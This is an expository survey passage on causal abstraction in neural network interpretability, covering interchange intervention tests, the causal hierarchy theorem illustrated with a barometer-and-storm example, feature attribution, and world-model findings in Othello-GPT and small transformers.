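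Such an altered state can also behave differently in another context. When there is an extra input and a third possible answer, "C", it gives "A" for some values of that input and "C" for others, including values at which no ordinary state would give "C". A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss this.

Parasite features can be harder to notice, because checking whether altered states look unusual may not catch them. The network may use the steering direction all the time, as it does the direction for verb number, and a swap may produce a state that other inputs produce naturally.

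Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered state towards the average of ordinary states with the same high-level values. When they repeated the experiment in which Alpaca compares a price with a range, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. In the gender example, the ordinary feminine state is (1, −0.5), so the penalty would pull the altered state back towards one that produces a singular verb, making the false alignment less effective. Grant and colleagues claim only that the penalty reduces the risk, because even a small departure from ordinary states can activate a hidden pathway.

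### Whether the network has to use the variable

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what a faithful variable is. Makelov and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues think that an explanation should describe what the network does when nobody intervenes. A variable that affects the output only because a swap joined two unrelated directions does not meet this requirement, even if it accurately predicts the results of further swaps.

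Wu and colleagues use a different standard, by which a high-level model with an IIA of 100% faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. They would consider a normally silent pathway, if well supported by evidence, an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this argument. In their copying network, rotating the hidden state makes the supposedly illusory direction play the role of h₃, so which of the two counts as genuine depends on the choice of coordinates. But they argue that real networks have natural boundaries, such as those between attention heads and MLP layers, and that an explanation should respect them.

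Grant and colleagues say that what the swaps show depends on the claim. "Overwriting this coordinate lowers Llama's answer by 10" is a claim about control, and the swaps support it directly. "Llama adds by carrying" is a claim about how Llama normally reaches its answers, so it matters whether the coordinate plays any part in them. Control alone doesn't establish the method, because the claims about control for all ten amounts can be true together, but Llama can't be adding by ten incompatible methods.

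A claim about ordinary use therefore needs other checks besides a high IIA, and each of these has gaps. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every contribution to a token's state passes through it, but Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features there. Swapping a whole component can reveal that a direction inside it has no natural effect, but the swap would also show no effect if two real contributions cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Training the map on absurd targets, as Sutter and colleagues did with the other nine amounts, takes little work and shows how easily the map can produce a false pass.

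None of this shows that Llama adds without a carry. Sutter and colleagues note that the model could store the carry non-linearly, in which case their map would not detect it.

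## A barometer, a storm and two environments with the same data

A high-level model can be wrong about the environment even if a network uses all of the model's variables. An example with a barometer and storms shows this.

In environment A, the air pressure is low on half of all days. The barometer shows "high risk" on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others. The pressure causes both, and the barometer has no effect on the weather. After a high-risk reading, the pressure is low with a probability of 0.9, so the probability of a storm is

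0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

After a low-risk reading, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

In environment B, the barometer causes storms, and the pressure has no effect. The barometer shows "high risk" on a random half of days. It is connected to a machine that makes a storm with a probability of 0.74 after a high-risk reading and 0.26 after a low-risk one.

A logbook of readings and storms would have the same statistics in both environments. But if a visitor pushes the needle to "high risk" every morning, storms in A still come on half of all days, just as they would if the visitor pushed it to "low risk". The effect of the reading on the probability of a storm in A is therefore 0. In B, the probability of a storm is 0.74 when the visitor pushes the needle to "high risk" and 0.26 when the visitor pushes it to "low risk", so the effect is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

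Suppose a network forecasts storms from the reading. Its input x is 1 for "high risk" and 0 for "low risk", its one hidden unit copies the input (h = x), and its output is 0.26 + 0.48h. In both environments, this is the best possible forecast from the reading alone. The high-level model is Reading → Risk → Storm, where the reading sets the risk and the risk sets the probability of a storm. To test it, a researcher aligns Risk with h and swaps h between inputs. With a low-risk base and a high-risk source, the forecast rises from 0.26 to 0.74, as the high-level model predicts. The other pairs agree too, so IIA is 100%. The researcher can run this test without observing the weather or knowing which environment the logbook came from.

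The high-level model describes the network correctly in both cases. Read as a description of the environment, it implies that pushing the needle changes the weather, which is true in B and false in A.

### What goes into the score

This swap test is very easy because the network has only one input. A harder test would have the same limitation, because the environment's equations don't appear in the definition of IIA. Geiger and colleagues (2023) define the score in terms of the network, the high-level model, the alignment (including the rotation) and the inputs.

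The 2023 definition counts every combination of inputs equally. In practice, researchers usually draw a sample, so the environment can affect the score through how often each input occurs. If two environments produce inputs with the same frequencies, a given network has the same IIA in both, even if the outcomes differ. In a third environment with the same readings but no storms, the network's forecasts would be very inaccurate and its IIA would still be 100%.

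The environment also influences the network through training. But A and B produce the same observational distribution, so a given training procedure is equally likely to produce any particular network in either one. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | pass) / P(B | pass) = P(A) / P(B) × P(pass | A) / P(pass | B).

The last fraction is 1, so someone who thought A and B equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards. The same reasoning applies to alignments learned by DAS, to comparisons with random networks, and to tests on inputs the researcher makes up. This reasoning assumes that the environment affects the network only through the logbook. A designer who knows that barometers don't cause storms could build that knowledge into the network, but it would then come from the designer.

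A pass can still be informative about the observational distribution. If someone lost the logbook, the trained network would preserve the fact that storms tended to follow high-risk readings, but not the reason they did.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Every environment has rivals like environment B, though the machine in B may seem contrived. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this as part of the causal hierarchy theorem, which covers structural causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The background variables may depend on one another in any way.

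For a given model, the interventional level "collapses" to the observational level if every model with the same observational distribution also has the same interventional distributions. The counterfactual level can collapse to the interventional level in the same sense. According to the theorem, the models for which any collapse happens have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

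The result is stronger for observations and interventions, because that collapse never happens. If one variable in a model affects another, we can build a rival that produces the same data but in which one hidden variable sets all the others, so forcing one recorded variable never changes another. Environment A is such a rival to environment B.

Even if no variable affects any other in one model, a rival model that produces the same data can contain an effect that never appears in them. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which two fair coins are flipped for each patient. A patient is treated if the coins match. The patient recovers if the first coin is heads, or if the first is tails, the second is heads and the patient is treated. Normally the second condition is never met, because patients with tails and then heads go untreated. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do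 half of the untreated. But if a hospital treated everyone, 75% would recover.

The data can even suggest the opposite of the real effect. In another of their examples, doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this invented population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But survival would be 25% if doctors gave the drug to everybody and 40% if they gave it to nobody. A network trained on these records could pass a swap test for a high-level model in which the drug improves survival, but a health service that relied on that model as a description of its patients would harm them.

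More powerful networks have the same problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model, in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Unlike the storm forecaster, this model is meant to answer questions about interventions on the environment.

Xia and colleagues proved that for every structural causal model of the kind described above, some neural causal model matches it on all three levels. But they also proved a neural version of the hierarchy theorem, under which matching the observational distribution doesn't guarantee that a neural causal model also matches the interventional one, except in a set of environments with measure zero. A larger network or a longer logbook of the same kind would not change this.

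Under both theorems, data can still limit the range of possible effects. In the barometer example, 37% of days have both a high-risk reading and a storm. Forcing the reading to "high risk" changes nothing on days when it would have been high anyway, so storms would come on at least 37% of days. They would come on at most 87%, because the forced reading could be followed by a storm on anywhere from none to all of the 50% of days that had low readings. The same reasoning gives 13% to 63% for a forced low-risk reading. The effect of the reading therefore lies between −0.26 and 0.74, a range that includes the true values for both A and B. These limits come from the logbook, and the swap test does not narrow them.

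### Three effects that are easy to confuse

In environment A, "the effect of pressure" could mean its effect on the forecast or on the weather. Neither is the same as the effect of the network's internal variable. The table gives the change in the average forecast or in the probability of a storm when someone switches each variable from low risk to high risk.

| What someone changes | What they measure | Environment A | Environment B |
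|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | Forecast | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reading | Forecast | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reading | Storms | 0 | 0.48 |
| Pressure | Forecast | 0.384 | 0 |
| Pressure | Storms | 0.6 | 0 |

An interchange intervention measures the effect of an internal variable on the output, which is 0.48. The effect of the pressure on the output also depends on the barometer. In A, forcing the pressure to be low gives an average forecast of 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692, and forcing it to be high gives 0.308, so the effect is 0.384. The effect of the pressure on storms is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and does not depend on the network.

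The forecast responds less to the pressure than the storms do because the barometer makes errors. These errors make the best forecast less extreme, and they sometimes give the network the wrong reading. So a network can make the best forecast its input allows, have an IIA of 100%, and still respond to the pressure only about two-thirds as strongly as the storms do.

Researchers who work on feature attribution, which divides the credit for a prediction among the network's inputs, have had to make the same distinction. One popular method, Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each makes. It therefore has to fill in values for the inputs it hasn't added yet. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a function that returns the first of two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data,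 the inputs are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half.

When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. If the method infers a missing input from the known one, it attributes half of this difference, 0.25, to x₂, although the function ignores x₂. If the method draws each missing input from its usual distribution regardless of the other input, it attributes the whole 0.5 to x₁. Janzing and colleagues favour the second procedure because it corresponds to intervening on the function's inputs.

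To justify this, they separate an object's true features from the numbers someone enters into the algorithm. A person can change a number without changing the object, and the only causal fact their argument relies on is that the inputs cause the output. In a footnote, they add that this output is "not a property of the external world".

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the name "interventional" for values that explain the algorithm in this way, and "causal" for values that also include how the features affect each other in the world. Suppose the storm network also received the pressure but ignored it. In A, the pressure would get no credit from an interventional value, but it would get some from a causal value because changing the pressure changes the reading. Both measures are reasonable, but only the causal value requires knowledge of the environment.

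In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) measured an effect on a network and the corresponding effect on people. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become a review with terrible lobster and everything else the same. Five people rated each text from one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT to predict the ratings, using only one version of each review so that it couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

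| Aspect | Readers' ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. That seems right for food and noise, but BERT exaggerates the effect of service by about 45% and that of ambiance by about 37%. We know this only because people rewrote the reviews and other people rated the results. The ratings are still reactions to texts, so they show what matters to readers of reviews, which may differ from what matters to diners.

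They also tested how well several explanation methods could predict BERT's response to a rewritten review. A simple baseline that looked up BERT's rating of a different review with the same aspects did best overall. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, which removes a concept from the network's internal state, matched the baseline on the direction of the change. Most of the others did worse. So even a world variable's effect on the output can be hard to predict with methods that have access to a network's internals.

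### Installing a different model in the same environment

The barometer example has one network and two environments. Researchers can also do the reverse and train networks with different internal structures on the same task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose. It works like DAS, except that the researcher fixes the alignment and gradient descent changes the network's weights. If the loss reaches zero, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network for the swaps used in training.

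Their smallest example is another network that computes AND. It answered all four inputs correctly from the start, but its IIA was 81.25%. A single training step changed how the network computed AND, raising IIA to 100% and leaving the four answers unchanged.

The clearest larger example uses BERT and the dataset of sentence pairs about bakers and bread. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. When Geiger and colleagues aligned this variable with the sixth layer or a later one, interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100%. They also tried ordinary training with extra examples, made by exchanging phrases between sentences and labelling the results with the same high-level model. This version of BERT also answered perfectly, but its IIA was very low. The rules that determine the right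 label were the same for both networks, so they can't explain the difference in IIA.

In another experiment, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit was a pointer that determined which of the other three was the answer. The high-level model had a variable for each digit, and the network was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The researchers left certain combinations of digit and position out of the training data and used them for testing.

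| Training method | Correct, training data | Correct, new combinations | IIA, training data | IIA, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit | 99.6% | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Extra examples | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training and predicting each digit | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

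The network's success on new combinations depended on swaps between different grid positions, such as putting the state for a top-right digit where the state for a bottom-left digit belongs. Without these swaps, the network got only 0.09% of the new combinations right.

The third experiment used a network that turns written commands into movements on a grid. After ordinary training, the network produced the right sequence of movements for 42% of commands with unfamiliar combinations of size and shape. Interchange intervention training raised this to 66%, and to 75% when the network also had to predict the intermediate variables. On movements in a new direction, the scores were 0%, 0.3% and 15%, in the same order.

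The high-level models in these experiments matched the rules that the tasks' creators had used, which probably explains why they helped with new inputs. But the training method doesn't check for this match, so it can push a network towards any high-level model that gives the right answers, including one that is wrong about how the environment produces them. For example, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks on the same task to use different but equivalent formulas. Passing an interchange intervention test after this kind of training shows that the network was successfully trained towards a high-level model the researcher had already chosen.

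### Objections to "says nothing"

A network's internal structure could still help someone learn about its environment in at least three ways, but each depends on a further premise.

Networks may tend to mirror the process that produced their data. Training seems to favour simple solutions, and the real mechanism is often the simplest account of the data. If so, a high-level model that fits the network is more likely to fit the environment than one chosen at random. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer environment A to environment B, because training produces the same networks in both. Someone who prefers one must also assume that environments tend to have the kind of causal structure that training favours. To test that assumption, researchers need environments whose response to interventions they already know.

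The digit experiment gives a little evidence about mirroring. With ordinary training, IIA was 88.8% for the model with four separate digits, which matches how the images were composed. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolutions, operations that combine only neighbouring parts of an image and so keep distant parts separate. If so, the network resembles the images partly because the designers of convolutional networks assumed that neighbouring pixels belong together. That assumption suits photographs and handwritten digits, but it has no bearing on whether barometers cause storms. The resemblance was also fragile, since IIA fell to 20.6% on new combinations.

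Another objection is that scientists do infer causes from observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues agree, and say that their theorem is not a general impossibility result. But causal inference requires assumptions beyond those for studying associations, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out. Suppose the logbook also records the pressure, and a researcher assumes that the pressure affects both the reading and the storms and that they have no other common cause. The probability of a storm after forcing the reading to r is then

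P(storm | do(r)) = P(low) × P(storm | r, low) + P(high) × P(storm | r, high).

In A, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for either reading, so the effect is 0. The researcher gets this correct answer without intervening on the barometer.

The researcher's formula depends on the assumption about what causes what, though. Suppose that in a version of B, the machine works by changing the air pressure. The pressure matches the reading 90% of the time, and storms follow low pressure 80% of the time and high pressure 20% of the time. The reading, the pressure and the storms then have the same joint distribution as in A. But forcing the reading changes the probability of a storm by 0.48, because the reading affects the pressure, while the researcher's formula still gives 0.

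Xia and colleagues build such assumptions into their neural causal models. Given a diagram of which variables affect which, their algorithm works out whether the diagram and the data determine an effect, and estimates it if they do. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference in general as a procedure that takes a question, some data and a model containing the assumptions. A swap test can't replace those assumptions, because the reading affects the network's forecast whether or not it affects the storm.

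Weaker assumptions can also reveal some arrows. One is faithfulness, which says that when two variables are independent in the data, this is due to the causal structure and not a coincidence in the numbers. Suppose air pressure and sea temperature vary independently overall but are correlated on stormy days. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, both must have arrows pointing towards storms. However, faithfulness doesn't distinguish A from the version of B that changes the pressure, because in both, the reading and the storms are independent once we know the pressure. The hospital with the two coins violates faithfulness, since the treatment helps but is independent of recovery in the records.

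The third objection is that training data may come from experiments. If someone had set the barometer at random each morning and recorded the weather, the two logbooks would differ. In A, storms would follow either reading half the time, so a network trained on the records would learn to forecast 0.5 every day and would fail the swap test for Reading → Risk → Storm. In B, the network would still learn to forecast 0.74 and 0.26, and could pass. The test result would then depend on the environment's causal structure.

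But it would do so only because someone had intervened on the barometer, and the network's ordinary forecasts would already reveal the difference. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude from their theorem that answering a question on one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. An experiment on the barometer also doesn't show what other interventions, such as forcing the pressure, would do. Language models are a mixed case because their training text includes reports of other people's experiments. Agents that must choose well after many changes to their environment are another case, because their choices can reveal some of its causal structure.

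More precisely, then, a pass on its own gives no reason to prefer one environment over another that would have produced the same training data.

### Running the test on the environment

The mathematics of causal abstraction can test a model of an environment if the researcher intervenes in that environment. In the barometer example, the detailed system would then be the weather instead of the network. The researcher would push the needle, record the storms, and compare the result with the one predicted by Reading → Risk → Storm. The model would fail in environment A, where it predicts a difference of 0.48 and the researcher finds none, and it would pass in environment B.

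*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does this with ten simulated systems. In one, the detailed system is a gas of colliding particles and the high-level model is a gas law. In another, the detailed system simulates individual predators and prey, and the high-level model is two equations for the population sizes. The others include heat spreading through a material, a network of genes, electronic circuits, a MOS 6502 processor and a small transformer whose program the researchers know. Each system has a high-level model that experts accept and several deliberately broken versions of that model.

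They then compared more than thirty measures of whether a high-level model is valid, and those based on causal abstraction did best. Measures of how well the model fits ordinary observations, or of how much information the variables share, didn't reliably separate the right models from the broken ones.

The study proposes a measure called causal abstraction error. A program chooses random values for some of the high-level variables, sets the detailed variables to matching values, runs both systems, and averages the difference between the results. It also disturbs the parts of the detailed system that the high-level model leaves out, which should not change the results if those parts are irrelevant.

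In six small experiments with deliberately hidden faults, this measure detected all six, while IIA detected only two. IIA compares only the final outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate variables. Two of the faults were detectable only by disturbing the parts that the high-level model left out. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a good model from a broken one. The gas needed more because its results varied more from run to run. The number of interventions needed to find an error also grows in proportion to the error's rarity.

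In the gas simulation, a pass is evidence about the simulated gas, because the program sets the particles' states directly. Whether the gas law holds for a real gas depends on the simulation's accuracy, and checking that requires measurements on a container of gas.

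## Transformers trained on Othello games and on common-cause data

Some networks contain variables that match the process behind their data. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. Researchers found a record of the board inside it. A more recent example is a set of very small transformers that infer a hidden common cause from its effects. In both cases, the researchers could recognise the match because they already knew how the data was produced.

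### From a list of moves to a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The player then turns over all the trapped discs, so a single move can change the colour of discs several squares away.

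Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each list contains only the squares where players put their discs. It leaves out the discs' colours, which discs turned over, and any description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million random games, the network's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

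They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares when trained on the seventh layer's activations, but on at least 25.4% when trained on a random network. The low error rate therefore depended on what the network had learned, not only on the power of the probe.

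To test whether the network uses this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They had to repeat this over several layers, because later layers otherwise restored the old board from earlier positions in the list. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones that were missing. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 with unedited activations. On another 1,000 edited boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

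In this test, the rules of Othello are the high-level model, each edit sets one of its variables, and the score measures how closely the network's output agrees with the rules. The test has the same form as one that uses interchange interventions, but these edits are not interchange interventions because the new state doesn't come from a source input.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict a slightly different variable from the one the network uses. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found this encoding, even in a one-layer version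 of the network.

The two descriptions of the board are easy to convert into each other, but not with a linear map. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. The disc's color depends on whether two facts match, as in XOR, so a linear probe can't compute it from one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is.

Editing became much simpler with the right variable. To turn a disc over, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

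These results are hard to explain with a direction that only steers the output, like the one in Llama's addition. Flipping a disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, and the surrounding discs determine which. A vector that only raised or lowered the probability of certain squares would get most of these cases wrong, so the network must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board.

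Both pairs of labels are equally correct about the game, so only experiments on the network could show which pair it uses. Nanda and colleagues give this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", because a person looking at the board would naturally choose black and white.

A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a suitable baseline, because the list of moves reveals much of the board even if flips are ignored. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained baseline classifiers whose only input was which player had placed a disc on each square, with no flips applied. With black and white labels, these classifiers got 80% of squares right and the linear probe got 74%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

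*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the idea on other language models with a different method and also found evidence that they represent the board.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts alongside its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves increasingly often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. A simpler shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Even then, the network responded to edits of the board, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988.

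The network also computes its representation of the board using many small rules. An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes one of them. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is wrong when B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, and later layers must correct it. The report also found 610 neurons that each detect patterns of discs that make one move legal. Neurons in three of the layers accurately detected about 75% of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal in Othello.

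Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

They then switched off the neurons for a pattern that makes a particular move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where this pattern made it legal, and in 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that there are other mechanisms they haven't found.

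A network could also predict legal moves from an incomplete representation of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests networks by how well they transfer to new tasks, fine-tuned a model trained on a million Othello games to output the board. When the model's board was wrong, it often still allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

Whether local rules count as evidence against the network having a model of the game depends on what one expects such a model to look like. In the discussion under the 2024 report, one reader noted that a standard circuit for adding numbers in a fixed number of steps also consists of many simple local operations, yet it adds perfectly. Another reader explained why a transformer can't update the previous board after each move, as a person would. Once the network has completed the board after move 20 at some layer, only later layers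 can use it to compute the board after move 21. A game can need up to 60 updates in a row, and the network has eight layers.

Othello-GPT only partly matches the game. The network has a variable for each square, and the board determines the legal moves as it does in the game. But in the game, each board comes from the one before it, while the network largely reconstructs each board from the list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations only at the latest move, so their experiment didn't test whether turning over a disc would affect later boards, as it would in a real game.

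### What the researchers had to know

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that helps to separate the different claims. Let w be the state of the world and α the process of observation that turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

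φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

The function φ maps the state of the world to the state of the model, and g maps the activations to it. The equation requires both to give the same state of the model. The functions have to be simple for the same reason that alignment maps must be simple.

They add three conditions for more interesting cases:

- The model is "learned" if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input.
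- It is "emergent" if no comparably simple function could read it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would force the network to contain it.
- It is "causal" if the state of the model determines some aspect of the network's output.

Othello-GPT plausibly meets all three. Garg's comparison supports the first, and the edits support the third. The second is plausible because different boards can have the same legal moves, so the output doesn't determine the whole board. The next table shows how researchers established each part of the match.

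| Part of the definition | In Othello-GPT | How researchers established it |
|---|---|---|
| World to model | From a game to its board | They applied the rules to the list of moves |
| Activations to model | From activations to "mine", "yours" or "empty" | They trained probes on boards worked out from the rules |
| Model to output | From the board to the legal moves | They edited the activations and compared the output with the rules |

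The rules of Othello appear in every row because researchers needed them to choose the board as the high-level variable, label the boards for the probes, and work out which moves should be legal after an edit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a list of moves determines a board only together with the rules. Determining the board also requires a convention that links each token to a square. Without the rules and the convention, the activations would have no known connection to discs.

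Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, show that the choice of rules matters. They invented variants of Othello, including one in which a player flips only the outermost discs in a trapped row. Many move sequences are legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of the two games and could read both boards from its activations with linear probes.

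They also found a small circuit that influences which game's rules the network applies when the list fits both. Before any intervention, 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games went to the ordinary game's moves. Pushing the circuit one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 1%. A researcher who knew only the ordinary rules would have found a good match with the ordinary board and could easily have missed the other game's board.

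However, a wrong set of rules can fail the test. In another variant, players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over, and after about a dozen moves a random game of this variant is almost never also a legal game of ordinary Othello. In a network trained on both games, and on long lists of moves that were legal in both, probes for the ordinary board were about 99% accurate, while probes for the variant's board were only about 67% accurate. So the experiments can distinguish between sets of rules that a researcher has thought of. Chawla and colleagues knew which rules to test for because they had written the variants themselves.

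In another experiment, they kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that a token that had stood for one square now stood for another. A network trained on both versions represented the two boards in almost the same way, apart from a rotation. The similarity between the probes was 0.98 after the best rotation, compared with 0.68 for random probes. The network had learned the pattern of relations between squares. The researcher has to add which physical square each token refers to.

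### Turning over a disc outside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in terms of states. They leave the effects of actions on those states to future work, and none of their conditions concerns what would happen if someone changed the world. The storm forecaster's hidden unit would satisfy the basic equation whether or not the barometer causes storms, because the unit matches the barometer reading in both environments. The unit wouldn't count as learned, though, because the reading is already in the input.

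We can imagine two programs that generate random Othello games. The first keeps a board in memory, picks a random legal move and updates the board. The second keeps only a list of moves. Before each turn, it replays the game to work out which moves are legal, and it also draws the current board on a screen. If an engineer flips a disc in the first program's memory, the program will pick its next moves from those that are legal on the changed board. Flipping a disc on the second program's screen doesn't affect its moves.

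As with the two barometer environments, both programs produce the same data, so no experiment on the network could reveal which one generated its training games. "Turning over this disc changes the legal moves" would be true of the network in both cases and of the board in the first program, but false of the board on the second program's screen. Researchers don't normally worry about this with Othello because they already know from the rules that the current board determines the legal moves.

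The players' moves are a more favourable case, because a network trained on the random games can learn the moves' effects from observation alone. Every move is recorded, and nothing hidden influences which legal move comes next, so what usually follows a move is also what would follow if someone forced that move.

This isn't generally true of games between people. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games. In such games, a bad move suggests a weak player, who will probably make more bad moves later. Forcing a strong player to make the same move would not make them weak. A network that predicts what usually comes next would still wrongly predict more bad moves, even if it had a perfect record of the board.

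### Inferring a common cause from its effects

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) name the two kinds of causal claim. Within-model causality concerns the mechanisms that operate inside the network as it processes an input. Behind-data causality concerns the causal processes outside the network that generated the data, to the extent that the network represents and uses information about them.

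Some earlier experiments made the two hard to tell apart because each token in their data depended on the token a fixed number of places before it. A network that learns to look back that many places has an attention pattern that matches the process that generated the data, but the task's design guarantees this match. Mohammadpour and Franke wanted data in which a token's position doesn't reveal its causal role.

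The common-cause data have three variables, a parent and two children, which can each be + or −. The parent is + half the time, and each child independently copies it with a probability that depends on the context. The three contexts have copying probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%, and each has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. A program draws the parent's value, then the children's, and writes down the three symbols in random order. The training data are long sequences of these triplets.

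When the parent's symbol comes last, the network has to infer the cause from its effects. In the 80% context, one + child means that the parent is + with a probability of 0.8. Two + children raise this to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94,

and two children that disagree bring it back to 0.5. The calculation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of + divided by the probability of −. Each + child adds log(0.8/0.2) and each − child subtracts the same amount.

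Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each, 15 for each choice of a held-out context. They never trained a network to predict the parent after both children in its held-out context. The network saw the two children together there and learned to predict the parent from one child, but it had to learn from the other contexts how to combine two children. The error on these withheld predictions was about ten times the overall error but far below that of a random baseline.

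The networks' predictions also reflected the independence relations in the data. Once the parent's symbol had appeared, changing it shifted the prediction for the remaining child by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60. Changing the other child's symbol made almost no difference, which is correct because a child gives no further information about its sibling once the parent is known.

### How the small transformers combine evidence

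The networks are small enough to explain in some detail. The vector for each symbol has one part that identifies the variable and another that gives its value. Only one of the two attention layers is important, and it roughly averages the vectors of the two symbols so far.

The average shows which way the evidence points. Along one direction, two + children give a positive value, two − children give a negative value, and a + child and a − child cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke call this direction the belief coordinate. But two + children have the same average as a single + child, while the log-odds should be twice as large.

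The network compensates for this in its final normalisation step, which divides the state by its size. The parts that identify the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third. The state therefore shrinks when there are two symbols, and dividing by a smaller number gives the belief coordinate more weight. In the held-out context, the state shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, which explains why the network gave too little weight to the second child there.

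To test whether the network uses the belief coordinate as a Bayesian would, Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the state along it by different amounts and recorded two predictions, one for the parent and one for the remaining child. If the parent is + with probability q, then in the 80% context the child should be + with probability

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q).

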